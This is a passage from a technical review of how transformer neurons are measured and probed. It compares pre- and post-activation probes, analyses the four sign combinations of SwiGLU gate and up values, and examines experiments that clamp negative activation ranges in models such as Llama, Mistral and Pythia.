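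For features of a whole text, such as its language, they averaged each neuron's outputs over all the tokens. The average post-activation can contain information that the average pre-activation lacks, which is impossible at a single token. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activations are 2 and −2 in one text and both 0 in another. The average pre-activation is 0 for both texts, but the average GELU output is about 0.95 for the first and 0 for the second.

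### Direct comparisons in recent models

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, compared pre-activations and post-activations in a vision transformer with 86 million parameters and GELU units. They trained linear probes on 11 image classification datasets, using the vector of one special token that stands for the whole image, so they did no averaging. For each quantity, they reported the accuracy at its best layer. The table also includes the normalised vector that enters the MLP block.

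| Dataset | MLP input | Pre-activation | Post-activation | Post minus pre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar10 | 92.20 | 92.28 | 85.30 | −6.98 |
| Cifar100 | 69.97 | 68.98 | 69.75 | +0.77 |
| Cifar10, altered contrast | 79.05 | 78.15 | 80.20 | +2.05 |
| Cifar10, Gaussian noise | 58.10 | 58.75 | 61.85 | +3.10 |
| Cifar10, motion blur | 67.75 | 66.80 | 71.15 | +4.35 |
| Cifar10, snow | 67.30 | 67.35 | 69.30 | +1.95 |
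| Cifar10, speckle noise | 59.95 | 59.90 | 63.35 | +3.45 |
| Clipart | 48.37 | 45.74 | 49.34 | +3.60 |
| Sketch | 33.07 | 31.11 | 34.90 | +3.79 |
| Flowers102 | 96.62 | 96.44 | 91.64 | −4.80 |
| Pet | 89.51 | 88.47 | 83.46 | −5.01 |

The post-activation did better on eight datasets and the pre-activation on three, but those three losses were large, so the post-activation's average advantage is only about 0.6 points. Five of its eight wins come from corrupted versions of a single dataset. Odonnat and colleagues conclude that post-activations are the best place to probe when the images differ strongly from those the model was trained on. They suggest the activation function may filter out noise. Width can't explain the gap, because both quantities have one value per unit.

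The first two columns of numbers show roughly how much such results can vary for uninteresting reasons. By the rank argument in the previous section, linear probes on the MLP input and on the pre-activations can express the same rules if the weight matrix has full column rank, yet their measured accuracies differ by up to 2.6 points. A 2-point lead for the post-activation on one dataset is therefore weak evidence, though the lead's consistency across the corrupted images and drawings is more convincing.

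A larger study found a similar result for images and the opposite for text. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) probed 15 vision models on 18 datasets, giving 270 combinations. The post-activation was the best place to probe in 64.8% of them. The normalised MLP input came second at 9.3%, so the pre-activation was best in at most 9.3%. However, the study averaged over all the patches of an image, which, as explained above, can give post-activations information that averaged pre-activations lack.

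The same study covered nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text classification tasks. Probes worked best on the normalised MLP input in eight of the nine models. In gated blocks, the study's "pre-activation" is the gate value g and its "post-activation" is the gated product h. Since the MLP input beat h in those eight models, the gated unit seems to make some information harder for a linear probe to read, at least on these tasks. This doesn't show that g beats h in practice, because a probe on g can in principle match one on the MLP input but has more weights to fit from the same data.

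The study did not probe SiLU(g) or the up value u separately. No well-known work from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare linear probes on all four quantities in a language model, although less well-known work may do so. There is even less evidence about decisions, because the labels in both studies describe the image or the text, not what the model chose.

Probes for deployed models use neither pre-activations nor post-activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. They tried many ways of combining information across tokens, but all their probes read the residual stream at a middle layer.

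The residual stream is neither a pre-activation nor a post-activation. Every earlier layer has added its output to it, so a linear probe on it computes a weighted sum of all earlier post-activations and the contributions of attention. The next block's pre-activations are weighted sums of the residual stream after normalisation. The stream is a natural place to probe for someone who only wants to detect a harmful request, but probing it does not help to determine what a particular unit contributes.

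### Which number counts as a neuron's activation

Researchers who study single gated neurons disagree about which number to use. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report their own internal values, such as a neuron's activation at a given word. They had the models report SiLU(g), reasoning that it is a continuous number that represents how active the neuron is.

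This reason also applies to g, u and h, which are continuous too. SiLU(g) also leaves out u, the other half of the unit. If SiLU(g) is 2 and u is 0.01, the neuron counts as highly active by this measure but passes on only 0.02. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on protein sequences, instead uses the gated product, defining a neuron's activation as the number that multiplies its outgoing weights. This definition is better for studying what a neuron contributes, while SiLU(g) is more useful for studying how far the gate is open.

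### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would record every quantity at the same tokens in the same texts and use the same training-test split. In a plain block, z and f(z) have equal width, so their probes have equally many weights. In a gated block, g, SiLU(g), u and h also have equal width, but g and u together have twice as many values. To compare that pair with h, a researcher could first project the pair and h to the same number of dimensions, but should still tune each probe's penalty on large weights separately.

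Probe size can greatly affect accuracy. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes to detect concepts such as "investigation" in language models, and accuracy for Llama-3-8B ranged from 61% to 90% depending on the number of probe parameters. Variation that large could easily hide a difference between pre-activations and post-activations.

Scale matters for a similar reason. In the earlier example with sums of −2 and −6, the pre-activations differ by 4 and the GELU outputs by about 0.046. A probe on the outputs needs a weight 88 times as large to produce the same difference in its score, and a penalty on large weights would discourage this. Standardising each unit (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) removes most of this disadvantage, but it also gives a unit that is nearly always inactive as much influence as one that is often active. It would be best to report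 results with and without standardisation.

Researchers can check for memorisation by training a probe on random labels. A block in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 16,384 units, and a linear probe with that many weights can usually fit any labels on 10,000 examples. A probe trained on random labels should do no better than chance on new examples. A stricter control gives each word a fixed random label in both the training and the test set, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. *What are They Thinking?* includes controls with random labels and with random vectors in place of the model's own.

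An untrained network is just as important a control, because Alain and Bengio's probes improved from 8% to 2% error on random weights alone. If post-activations beat pre-activations by 5 points in a trained network and by 4 in an untrained one, training accounts for little of the advantage. Choosing the best layer on validation data is also important. Both vision studies picked the best layer after seeing the results, which makes their best accuracies somewhat higher than they would be on fresh data.

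If a linear probe does better on pre-activations than on post-activations, or the reverse, a researcher can train a small nonlinear probe to find out whether the information is missing from one or just harder to read there. If the nonlinear probe does equally well on both, the information is probably present in both but easier for a linear probe to read in one. Nonlinear probes need several training runs because, as Kramár and colleagues found, their results vary a lot with the random starting weights. A linear probe trained by logistic regression doesn't get stuck in local optima.

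The choice of labels matters most when probes are used to study a model's decisions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A probe that has learned to always give the correct answer will agree with the model's choice 90% of the time, which makes it look like an excellent predictor of the model's decisions. But it will disagree with the model on all 100 questions the model got wrong. A researcher should therefore train one probe on the correct answers and another on the model's choices, and report their accuracy on the model's errors separately.

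Even a probe for correct answers may detect something else. Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons that could identify false statements. A probe on about 1,024 neurons reached 90% accuracy, but they suspect that it detected a reaction to unexpected words rather than a representation of truth. They did not probe for properties of the model's output, though they note that their method would allow it.

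### What a probe cannot show about use

Gurnee and colleagues argued for post-activations on the grounds that the network itself forms linear combinations of them, but it forms only some of the combinations that a probe could read. A block in Pythia 6.9B turns 16,384 post-activations into 4,096 numbers before adding them to the residual stream, so the block doesn't pass on most of these combinations. For example, if two units have the same outgoing weights, the block passes on only the sum of their outputs. A probe could predict a decision perfectly from the difference between the two outputs, even though later layers couldn't access that difference through these units.

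The same study's ablations show that a probe can succeed on a neuron whose removal barely affects the model's output. Probes had identified a neuron that responds to French text, and setting it to zero raised the smallest model's prediction error on French by an average of 8% per text. Removing one such neuron from the largest model raised the error by only 0.2%. Probes had also found neurons that track facts about people, such as their occupation, but removing these one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. Either the model had already computed the fact elsewhere, or other neurons carried the same information.

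Tang and colleagues found the same problem in models trained to report SiLU(g). The reports came from a linear readout of the last layer's residual stream, in effect a linear probe on a model fine-tuned to make the probe work better. On new text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. Tang and colleagues then replaced the neuron's value with a random number while the model was running and checked whether the reports changed to match. For neurons in late layers, the reports matched the new value no better than chance unless the word was at the very end of the text. Neurons in the second layer gave the best results, with correlations of up to 0.86.

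Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass, meaning that the report relies on signals that correlate with the neuron's value but do not depend on it. Such signals are readily available because g is a weighted sum of the normalised residual stream, and most of that stream continues past the neuron. When they also trained the models on overwritten values, the reports tracked the changes much more closely, especially in the middle layers.

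Even this test has a limit in a gated unit, because an overwritten SiLU(g) reaches later layers only after the unit multiplies it by u. If u is close to zero, the new value has almost no effect on those layers, so the model's reports could not track it, however well the model had learned to read its own neurons.

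## The four sign combinations of a SwiGLU neuron

A SwiGLU neuron adds h · w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is its column of output weights and h = SiLU(g) · u. The gate value g and the up value u can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases. Suppose a neuron's output weights point towards "review", so a positive h makes "review" more likely as the next word. Its up weights point the same way, so u is positive when the residual stream already points towards "review". Its gate weights respond to something unrelated, such as whether a noun is likely to come next.

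| g | u | SiLU(g) | h | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 3.52 | leans towards "review", and the neuron adds more of it |
| 2 | −2 | 1.76 | −3.52 | leans away from "review", and the neuron subtracts more |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | leans towards "review", and the neuron subtracts a little |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | leans away from "review", and the neuron adds a little |

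This neuron pushes the stream further in its current direction when the gate value g is positive and pushes it back when g is negative. The push back is weaker because SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so for negative g the size of h is at most about 0.28 times the size of u. Researchers call a gate open when g is above zero and closed otherwise, but a closed gate still lets a noticeable amount through unless g is very negative.

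### Equal products from different sums

With g = 1 and u = 1.104, SiLU(g) is about 0.731 and h is about 0.81. With g = −1 and u = −3, SiLU(g) is about −0.269 and h is again about 0.81. Later layers therefore receive the same contribution from the neuron, although the gate is open in the first case and weakly negative in the second.

For positive g, SiLU(−g) has the opposite sign to SiLU(g) and is smaller in magnitude by a factor of e^g. To produce an output of the same size, a gate value of −1 needs an up value 2.7 times as large as a gate value of 1 does, and a gate value of −3 needs one 20 times as large as a gate value of 3 does. A neuron with a closed gate can match the output of one with an open gate only if the gate value is weakly negative or the up value is very large.

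If the network usually chooses "review" in the first case but rarely in the second, g and u together predict the decision better than h does.

The two cases also respond differently to small changes in u. Raising u by 0.1 raises h by about 0.07 when g is 1 and lowers it by about 0.03 when g is −1.

### Why the sign of h has no fixed meaning

If we flip the signs of a neuron's up weights and output weights, u becomes −u and w_out becomes −w_out. The neuron then adds SiLU(g) · (−u) · (−w_out), the same as before. The two versions of the network compute the same function, but u and h have opposite signs in them. A positive h therefore has meaning only together with the direction of the output weights.

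Two neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined in the language model OLMo-7B illustrate this. Neuron 28.9766 (layer 28, neuron 9766, counting from zero) promotes the word "well" if h is positive. Its largest value, 18.63, came on "Oh" in a text that continued with ", well". Neuron 30.10972 promotes "when" if h is negative, because its output weights point away from "when".

The gate has no such symmetry. SiLU(−g) is not −SiLU(g), so flipping the gate weights would change what the neuron does. The sign of g is therefore meaningful by itself. The sign of the cosine similarity between the up weights and the output weights is also meaningful, because flipping both vectors leaves the similarity unchanged. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) The signs of the gate weights' similarities to the up weights and to the output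 weights are not meaningful separately.

The signs of one neuron's values differ between two publications. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze gave the largest value of h for neuron 31.9634 as 5.12, on a full stop before "Meanwhile", and the smallest as −3.48, on the word "door" before "often". Their later tool, GLUScope, gives the largest value as 3.48, on "door", and the smallest as −5.12. The neuron's behaviour is the same, but the signs of its up and output weights are both flipped in GLUScope.

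A linear probe can compensate for the flip by changing the sign of one weight. Averaging h over many neurons is riskier because the result depends on arbitrary signs.

### Sorting neurons by their weights

Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons of 12 models by comparing each neuron's reading weights with its writing weights. They treated a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 as clearly different from zero. For the gate weights they used only the size of the similarity, since its sign is arbitrary. This gives six classes, and the last column shows how the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B-0424 divide among them.

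| Class | Up weights and output weights | Gate weights and output weights | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | similar | similar or opposite | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | similar | neither | 34.7% |
| Depletion | opposite | similar or opposite | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | neither | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | neither | similar or opposite | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | neither | neither | 54.6% |

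The "review" neuron above is a conditional enrichment neuron. If the gate's own condition holds, the gate opens and the neuron strengthens the stream's existing "review" component, whether positive or negative. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, by an amount that depends on u.

The cut-off of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, and a neuron with a similarity of 0.49 counts as "orthogonal". When Gerstner and Schütze plotted the neurons individually, many in the orthogonal class formed groups centred on a positive or negative similarity between up and output weights, rather than clustering around zero.

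In most neurons the gate weights and the up weights are nearly perpendicular, but they may still respond to the same concept. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. They argue that it makes a neuron more selective, because h is strongly positive only when both g and u are positive. This is true for large outputs, but h is also positive, though smaller, when both g and u are negative, so a positive h alone doesn't show that both checks succeeded.

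The classification describes what a neuron does when its gate is open. If the gate is weakly negative, the effect reverses, so a conditional enrichment neuron weakens the direction it reads and a conditional depletion neuron strengthens it. How well the class names describe a neuron's behaviour therefore depends on how often its gate is closed.

### How often gates are closed

In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) examined ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. On average, 62% to 83% of the gates in the middle layers were closed at each token. Between 53% and 91% of the neurons in those layers were "strengthening" neurons, whose output weights point at least slightly the same way as their up weights. This criterion is looser than Gerstner and Schütze's cut-off of 0.5. Most of these neurons' gates are closed most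 of the time, so they usually subtract a small amount of the direction they read.

These small amounts add up. To measure their total effect, Dam and Gopalakrishnan nudged the residual stream in a random direction and measured how much the MLP block's output changed along that direction. On average, the output opposed the nudge, and strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for at least 59% of this opposition in every model. The block also counteracted what the previous layer had just written into the stream, but it counteracted what that layer had written at another token at least as strongly. The opposition therefore seems fairly indiscriminate rather than a correction of particular mistakes. It also holds only on average, since the blocks amplified between a fifth and a third of individual directions.

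This changes how to read the earlier finding that enrichment dominates the early layers of gated models. Judging by their weights, most neurons there seem to strengthen what they read, but in operation they mostly weaken it. Gerstner and Schütze noted the opposite pattern in older models with plain GELU units, where the neurons that look like depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers. They took this as evidence that the two kinds of model work quite differently inside. But the models may differ less in behaviour than in weights. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that GPT-2 and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model also weaken what they read on average, though they do so through active units whose output weights oppose their input weights.

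Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, reach a compatible result with a different approach. In the 405-million-parameter GELU models they trained, 83% of units wrote against the direction they responded to. For these ungated units, the weights alone are enough to infer the sign of the effect, because GELU's average slope is positive for nearly every unit. In a gated unit, the response to the up direction is multiplied by SiLU(g). If the gate is usually closed, that factor is negative on average, and the weights alone give the wrong sign.

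By contrast, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe gate activations as "mostly positive", which is partly why they analysed gate weights rather than up weights. One of their two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also among Dam and Gopalakrishnan's ten. Similarly, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that negative gate values are uncommon in most neurons, with examples from Gemma 3 4B.

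These claims are compatible with the count of closed gates if they refer to strong activations. SiLU limits how much a closed gate can pass on, so a neuron's largest outputs nearly always come from an open gate. If the claims refer to all tokens, they conflict with the count, at least for Llama. The count is better evidence of how often gates are closed because it covers every token in the sample, although the sample was small (16 documents of up to 192 tokens each).

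A strongly active neuron can behave like two detectors, depending on the sign of u. For the Gemma neuron that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* plots in detail, positive and negative up values were equally common when the gate was open. Across 300 neurons from three layers, strongly active neurons effectively responded to a direction close to either the sum or the difference of their up and gate weights. The formula predicts this because, when the gate is open, raising u always raises h, but raising g raises h if u is positive and lowers it if u is negative.

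### A neuron that promotes "again"

Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to look at the four combinations separately, and ran OLMo-7B-0424 on 45,734 texts totaling about 20 million tokens. For every neuron, they counted how often each sign combination occurred. For each combination, they also saved the 16 most extreme examples for each of g, SiLU(g), u and h.

Their main example is neuron 31.9634, in the model's last layer. In GLUScope's sign convention, its output weights point towards "again", while its gate and up weights both point away from it. The gate and up weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.72, so g and u should have the same sign most of the time. If the inputs were spread evenly in all directions around zero, the signs would agree on about 75% of tokens.

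| Gate value | Up value | Share of tokens | Most extreme h | Typical context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | next word is an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | "again" is the next word or a plausible one |
| positive | positive | together about 15% | 3.48 | no obvious pattern |
| negative | positive | | | no obvious pattern |

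In fact, the signs agree on at most 32% of tokens, so the inputs are evidently not spread evenly around zero. The mismatch would be explained if most tokens share a component in the residual stream that raises g and lowers u. The similarity of two weight vectors is therefore a poor guide to which signs occur in practice. The neuron's gate is also open on more than two thirds of tokens, which is unusual.

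When g is positive and u is negative, h is negative, so the neuron subtracts "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggested in their earlier paper that this may help the model choose "meanwhile" or "instead" over the somewhat similar "again".

When g and u are both negative, a neuron can strengthen a word it would otherwise weaken. For example, at the token "once" in a text that might continue with "again", the residual stream already contains some of the "again" direction. The neuron's gate and up weights point away from that direction, so both g and u are negative. SiLU(g) is then a small negative number, and multiplying it by the negative u gives a positive h. The neuron therefore adds more of "again" to the stream, although by its weights it is a depletion neuron.

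A conventional list of the texts with the largest post-activations would miss the "again" examples. Their outputs reach at most 1.58, while outputs from positive g and u reach 3.48, so texts such as the one with "door" before "often" are at the top of the list. A list of the most negative outputs would also miss the "again" examples, because their outputs are positive. An output of 1.58 from a closed gate still requires a strong input. Since SiLU(g) is never below −0.28, the up value must be −5.7 or lower.

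No threshold on h separates these cases well from the others, because the same values of h also occur when both sums are positive. Knowing g and u would at least make it possible to tell the two apart. Nobody appears to have tested how much better g and u are than h at predicting that the model will choose "again", but this neuron is a reason to do so.

There are also reasons not to generalise from it. Gerstner and Schütze originally picked six neurons, one per class, all from the last four layers and mostly because they had a clear effect on particular words. Neuron 31.9634 belongs to a class that makes up only 0.24% of the model's neurons. The interpretable examples are the most extreme of roughly 3.5 million tokens on which both values were negative, and the rest may have nothing to do with "again".

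### What counts as an active neuron

Researchers who study larger numbers of neurons need a rule for when a neuron is active. The rules in use disagree even on simple cases:

| g | u | h | Gate above zero? | Size of h above 0.5? | Sign of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.104 | 0.81 | yes | yes | positive |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | no | yes | positive |
| 2 | −2 | −3.52 | yes | yes | negative |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | no | yes | negative |
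| 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | yes | no | positive |

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a 2024 method for finding language-specific neurons, counts a neuron as active when the output of its activation function is above zero. In a SwiGLU model, this happens when g is above zero. LAPE then compares how often each neuron is active in each language and selects neurons that are active mainly in one or a few languages.

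This rule ignores u. Suppose a neuron has g = 2 on both French and English text, but u is 2 on French and −2 on English. LAPE would classify it as equally active in both languages and therefore not language-specific, even though it pushes the residual stream in opposite directions in the two languages. The rule also counts a neuron as active if g is large but u is close to zero, and as inactive in all the "again" cases of neuron 31.9634.

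Using the size of h avoids these problems, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses it to select strong activations for its analysis of directions. This method finds the tokens on which a neuron contributes a lot, whatever the state of the gate, but it mixes tokens on which the neuron promotes a word with tokens on which it suppresses the same word. If the list doesn't show the sign of h, the contexts may look unrelated.

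*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the signed value of h as the activation in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Positive and negative values can cancel when averaged. If h is 3 on half the tokens of a text and −3 on the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a neuron that never contributes anything. Taking the maximum over a text, as Avrahamy and colleagues do when they test descriptions of neurons, avoids this cancellation but misses strongly negative values.

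One solution is to treat positive and negative outputs as separate behaviours. In 2024, the AI research lab Transluce published automatically written descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with one for each neuron's strongly positive activations and another for its strongly negative ones. This fits the evidence from Gemma that strong activations fall into two groups according to the sign of u. But the sign of h is arbitrary, so two neurons' descriptions have nothing in common just because both are labelled "positive". Each positive description also covers two sign combinations. For neuron 31.9634, the positive description would probably cover the larger activations, where both sums are positive and there is no obvious pattern, and leave out the "again" cases.

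Listing all four combinations, as GLUScope does, preserves the most information. However, it produces four times as many lists as a single ranking by h, and many of them may be uninterpretable, as two of the four were for neuron 31.9634. The signs also don't record magnitude, so gate values of −0.01 and −1 are treated the same even though SiLU turns them into about −0.005 and −0.27.

### From observed signs to effects

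When the residual stream already promotes "again", the model might predict that word even without the neuron. Gerstner and Schütze say that "again" is already highly ranked in these cases.

In the last layer, one can calculate the neuron's direct contribution without an experiment, because only the final normalisation and the conversion to logits come after it. If each unit of h raises the logit of "again" by 0.5 relative to that of the next-best word, an output of 1.58 adds about 0.8 to the lead. Removing that output would change the top-ranked word if "again" led by 0.3 with the neuron active, but not if it led by 2. The text examples show that the neuron responds in the right contexts, but not how often its output changes the model's choice.

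This arithmetic isn't enough for neurons in earlier layers, because later layers respond to what these neurons write and may amplify, cancel or replace it. The average push back that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured is one such response. They also cite *Weakening Neurons*, a 2026 follow-up by Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze, which found that neurons whose output weights oppose their up weights have a strong effect when their gate values are negative.

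How often a sign combination occurs doesn't show how important it is. Gates are closed more often than open, but an open gate can pass on far more than a closed one. Researchers can find out whether a model's decisions depend on the many small negative values of SiLU(g) or on the few large positive ones only by removing one group or the other.

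## Interventions on the negative and positive ranges

To test whether language models use the negative range, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) replaced every negative pre-activation with zero in about 1% of a model's neurons and left the positive ones alone (*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*). The altered models became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

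### How Kong and colleagues chose the neurons

They looked for neurons whose pre-activations are far from normally distributed. For each neuron, they recorded the pre-activations on Wikipedia text, rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and computed their Wasserstein distance from the standard normal distribution. In one dimension, this distance is the average gap between the two sets of values when both are sorted and paired in order. It is close to 0 for a neuron with normally distributed pre-activations, and about 0.54 for one whose rescaled pre-activation is −1 half the time and 1 the other half.

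High-scoring neurons, which Kong and colleagues call Wasserstein neurons, tend to produce very different sums for similar inputs. The researchers also measured this tendency directly by comparing the distance between a neuron's sums for two inputs with the distance between the inputs. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of neurons by one measure included 80% to 91% of the top 1% by the other. Choosing neurons by the direct measure led to similar results.

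The intervention, called clamping, sets negative values to zero. In the Pythia models, which have plain GELU units, it replaces the pre-activation z with max(z, 0). In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which have gated neurons, it replaces the gate value g with max(g, 0). This removes any output a gated neuron would have produced at a negative gate value, whether the up value was positive or negative.

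### What clamping did to grammar

They tested the models on two collections of sentence pairs, in which one sentence of each pair is grammatical and the other is not. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs that cover many areas of grammar. TSE (Targeted Syntactic Evaluation) has about 350,000 pairs and focuses on subject-verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

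Any damage to a model might harm its grammar, so Kong and colleagues used two controls. In the random control, they clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In the matched control, they clamped enough of the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances to raise perplexity by the same amount. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Matching the effect of 1% of Wasserstein neurons took 50% of the neurons in Mistral, 20% in Qwen3 and 35% or 40% in Llama (the paper gives both figures).

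| Model | Test | Unaltered | 1% Wasserstein | Matched control | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

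Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance on TSE. Llama's accuracy dropped by 29 points, so clamping must have reversed the model's preference on at least 29% of the pairs. The matched control didn't lower TSE accuracy in either model, so a rise in perplexity doesn't by itself ruin these judgements. Accuracy fell much less on BLiMP, where the damage was greatest in a few of the 13 broad categories, such as subject-verb agreement. Qwen3 was more robust, losing 6.2 points on TSE, compared with 2.4 under the matched control.

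On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, the matched control did more harm than the Wasserstein clamp in Llama and Mistral. Llama's average score fell from 74% to 70% with the Wasserstein neurons clamped and to 63% in the matched control. Mistral's fell from 73% to 72% and 65%, respectively. This reversal rules out the possibility that clamping Wasserstein neurons harms every ability more than the control does, which the grammar scores alone could not. The reversal did not occur in Qwen3, where both interventions lowered the average from 75% to about 73%.

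Llama's errors on ordinary text are consistent with these results. Compared with the matched control, clamping the Wasserstein neurons raised the prediction error mostly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, rather than on nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Clamping only the first four layers raised errors on words like "ever" by 20%, while clamping later groups of layers had much weaker effects.

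### A neuron that separates "for" from "the"

To see what these neurons do with negative sums, Kong and colleagues examined neuron 5176 in the second MLP block of Pythia 1.4B. They formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens and looked for the pairs with similar inputs that the neuron separated most. Most of the top ten involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both sums were negative, but one was much more negative than the other.

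How much of such a difference reaches later layers depends on where the two sums lie. The pairs in this table are made up, but the arithmetic holds for any GELU neuron.

| Two pre-activations | Difference before GELU | Difference after GELU | After clamping and GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 and −4 | 3.3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| −3 and −5 | 2 | 0.004 | 0 |
| −0.3 and −1.39 | 1.09 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 2 and −1 | 3 | 2.11 | 1.95 |

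Two negative sums differ most after GELU when one is near the point where the function reaches its minimum and the other is much more negative. The neuron then outputs about −0.17 for one token and almost zero for the other, much like a switch with a small negative "on" value. Kong and colleagues report that an appreciable difference remains after GELU in neuron 5176, though it can't exceed 0.17 when both sums are negative.

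Other neurons in the same block make similar distinctions. Neuron 1168 separates "and" from various other words, and neuron 5776 separates numbers from other tokens. In every layer of Pythia 1.4B except the first, both sums were negative in at least 30% of the pairs that Wasserstein neurons separated most.

In Llama, such pairs were less common, and most of the strongly separated pairs had one positive and one negative gate value. Clamping harmed grammar most in the layers with more negative pairs. Kong and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. It may mean that separating words within the negative range is what matters, but they acknowledge that clamping could do more harm in these layers simply because it removes more there. As the last column of the table shows, clamping erases the whole difference between two negative sums but only a small part of the difference between 2 and −1.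 They rest their main claims on the clamping experiment itself.

### Changing the sign instead of removing the value

They also tried other changes to the Wasserstein neurons' activation function, and measured the effect on perplexity.

| Change | Output for negative g | Output for positive g | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the negative range | 0 | SiLU(g) | large increase |
| Straighten the positive range | SiLU(g) | g | very little change |
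| Zero the positive range | SiLU(g) | 0 | larger increase than zeroing the negative range |
| Reverse the negative outputs | −SiLU(g) | SiLU(g) | from 6.50 to 2277 with 2% of neurons changed |

Zeroing the positive range harmed prediction more than zeroing the negative range, so the positive values matter more overall, even in neurons chosen partly for their unusual negative values. This is expected because SiLU's positive outputs have no upper limit, while its negative outputs never go below −0.28.

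Reversing the sign of the negative outputs was worse still, and at 2% of neurons it did more harm than deleting the positive range. Kong and colleagues conclude that the sign of these small outputs carries essential information. This is plausible, but part of the harm comes from the size of the change. Replacing −0.27 with +0.27 changes the output by 0.54, twice as much as replacing it with zero. The reversal also gives a weakly closed gate the same output as a weakly open one, since SiLU(g) is about 0.27 when g is 0.45.

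A rough calculation suggests that the size of the change does not fully explain the damage. In Llama and Mistral, zeroing the negative range of 2% of neurons doubled perplexity, which adds 0.69 to the average loss per token (the natural logarithm of perplexity). The rise from 6.50 to 2277 adds 5.86, more than eight times as much. If the added loss grew with the square of the change, doubling the change would only quadruple the added loss. But damage can compound from layer to layer, so this does not prove that the sign itself matters. A better control would add random changes of 0.54 to the same neurons' outputs.

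A more important gap is that the random and matched controls compare Wasserstein neurons with other neurons, not the negative range with the positive range. To show that the loss of grammar is specific to the negative range, one would have to zero the same neurons' positive values and repeat TSE and BLiMP. If TSE accuracy also fell to 55%, that would suggest that grammar depends on these neurons and that damaging either half of their range is enough to disrupt it.

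### Whether the sum matters apart from the output

It would be easy to read these experiments as evidence that the pre-activation is more important than the post-activation. But clamping the pre-activation also changes the post-activation, and in a plain GELU neuron the two interventions are identical:

GELU(max(z, 0)) = max(GELU(z), 0)

GELU's output is negative exactly when its input is, so clamping before or after the function gives the same number, and the paper's title could also have referred to negative post-activations. In a gated neuron, SiLU(g) likewise has the same sign as g, but the gated product h may not, because its sign also depends on the up value.

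The clamping experiment shows that later layers use the negative range. Many interpretability methods treat a neuron as inactive when its pre-activation is negative, which is right for ReLU models but would miss the values that Llama and Mistral need for TSE. The experiment supports examining negative values on either side of the nonlinearity, but it gives no reason to prefer pre-activations or post-activations. A feedforward unit's pre-activation affects the rest of the network only through its post-activation, so no intervention on the unit could show that the pre-activation matters separately.

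### Models trained without a negative range

A trained model may depend on negative values even though it could have learned to do without them. *Through the Looking Glass* makes a related point about swapping activation functions when analyzing a trained GELU model.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) warns that a network trained with a different activation function would have a different distribution of pre-activations, so the effect of swapping the function after training is weak evidence of what training with the new function would produce.

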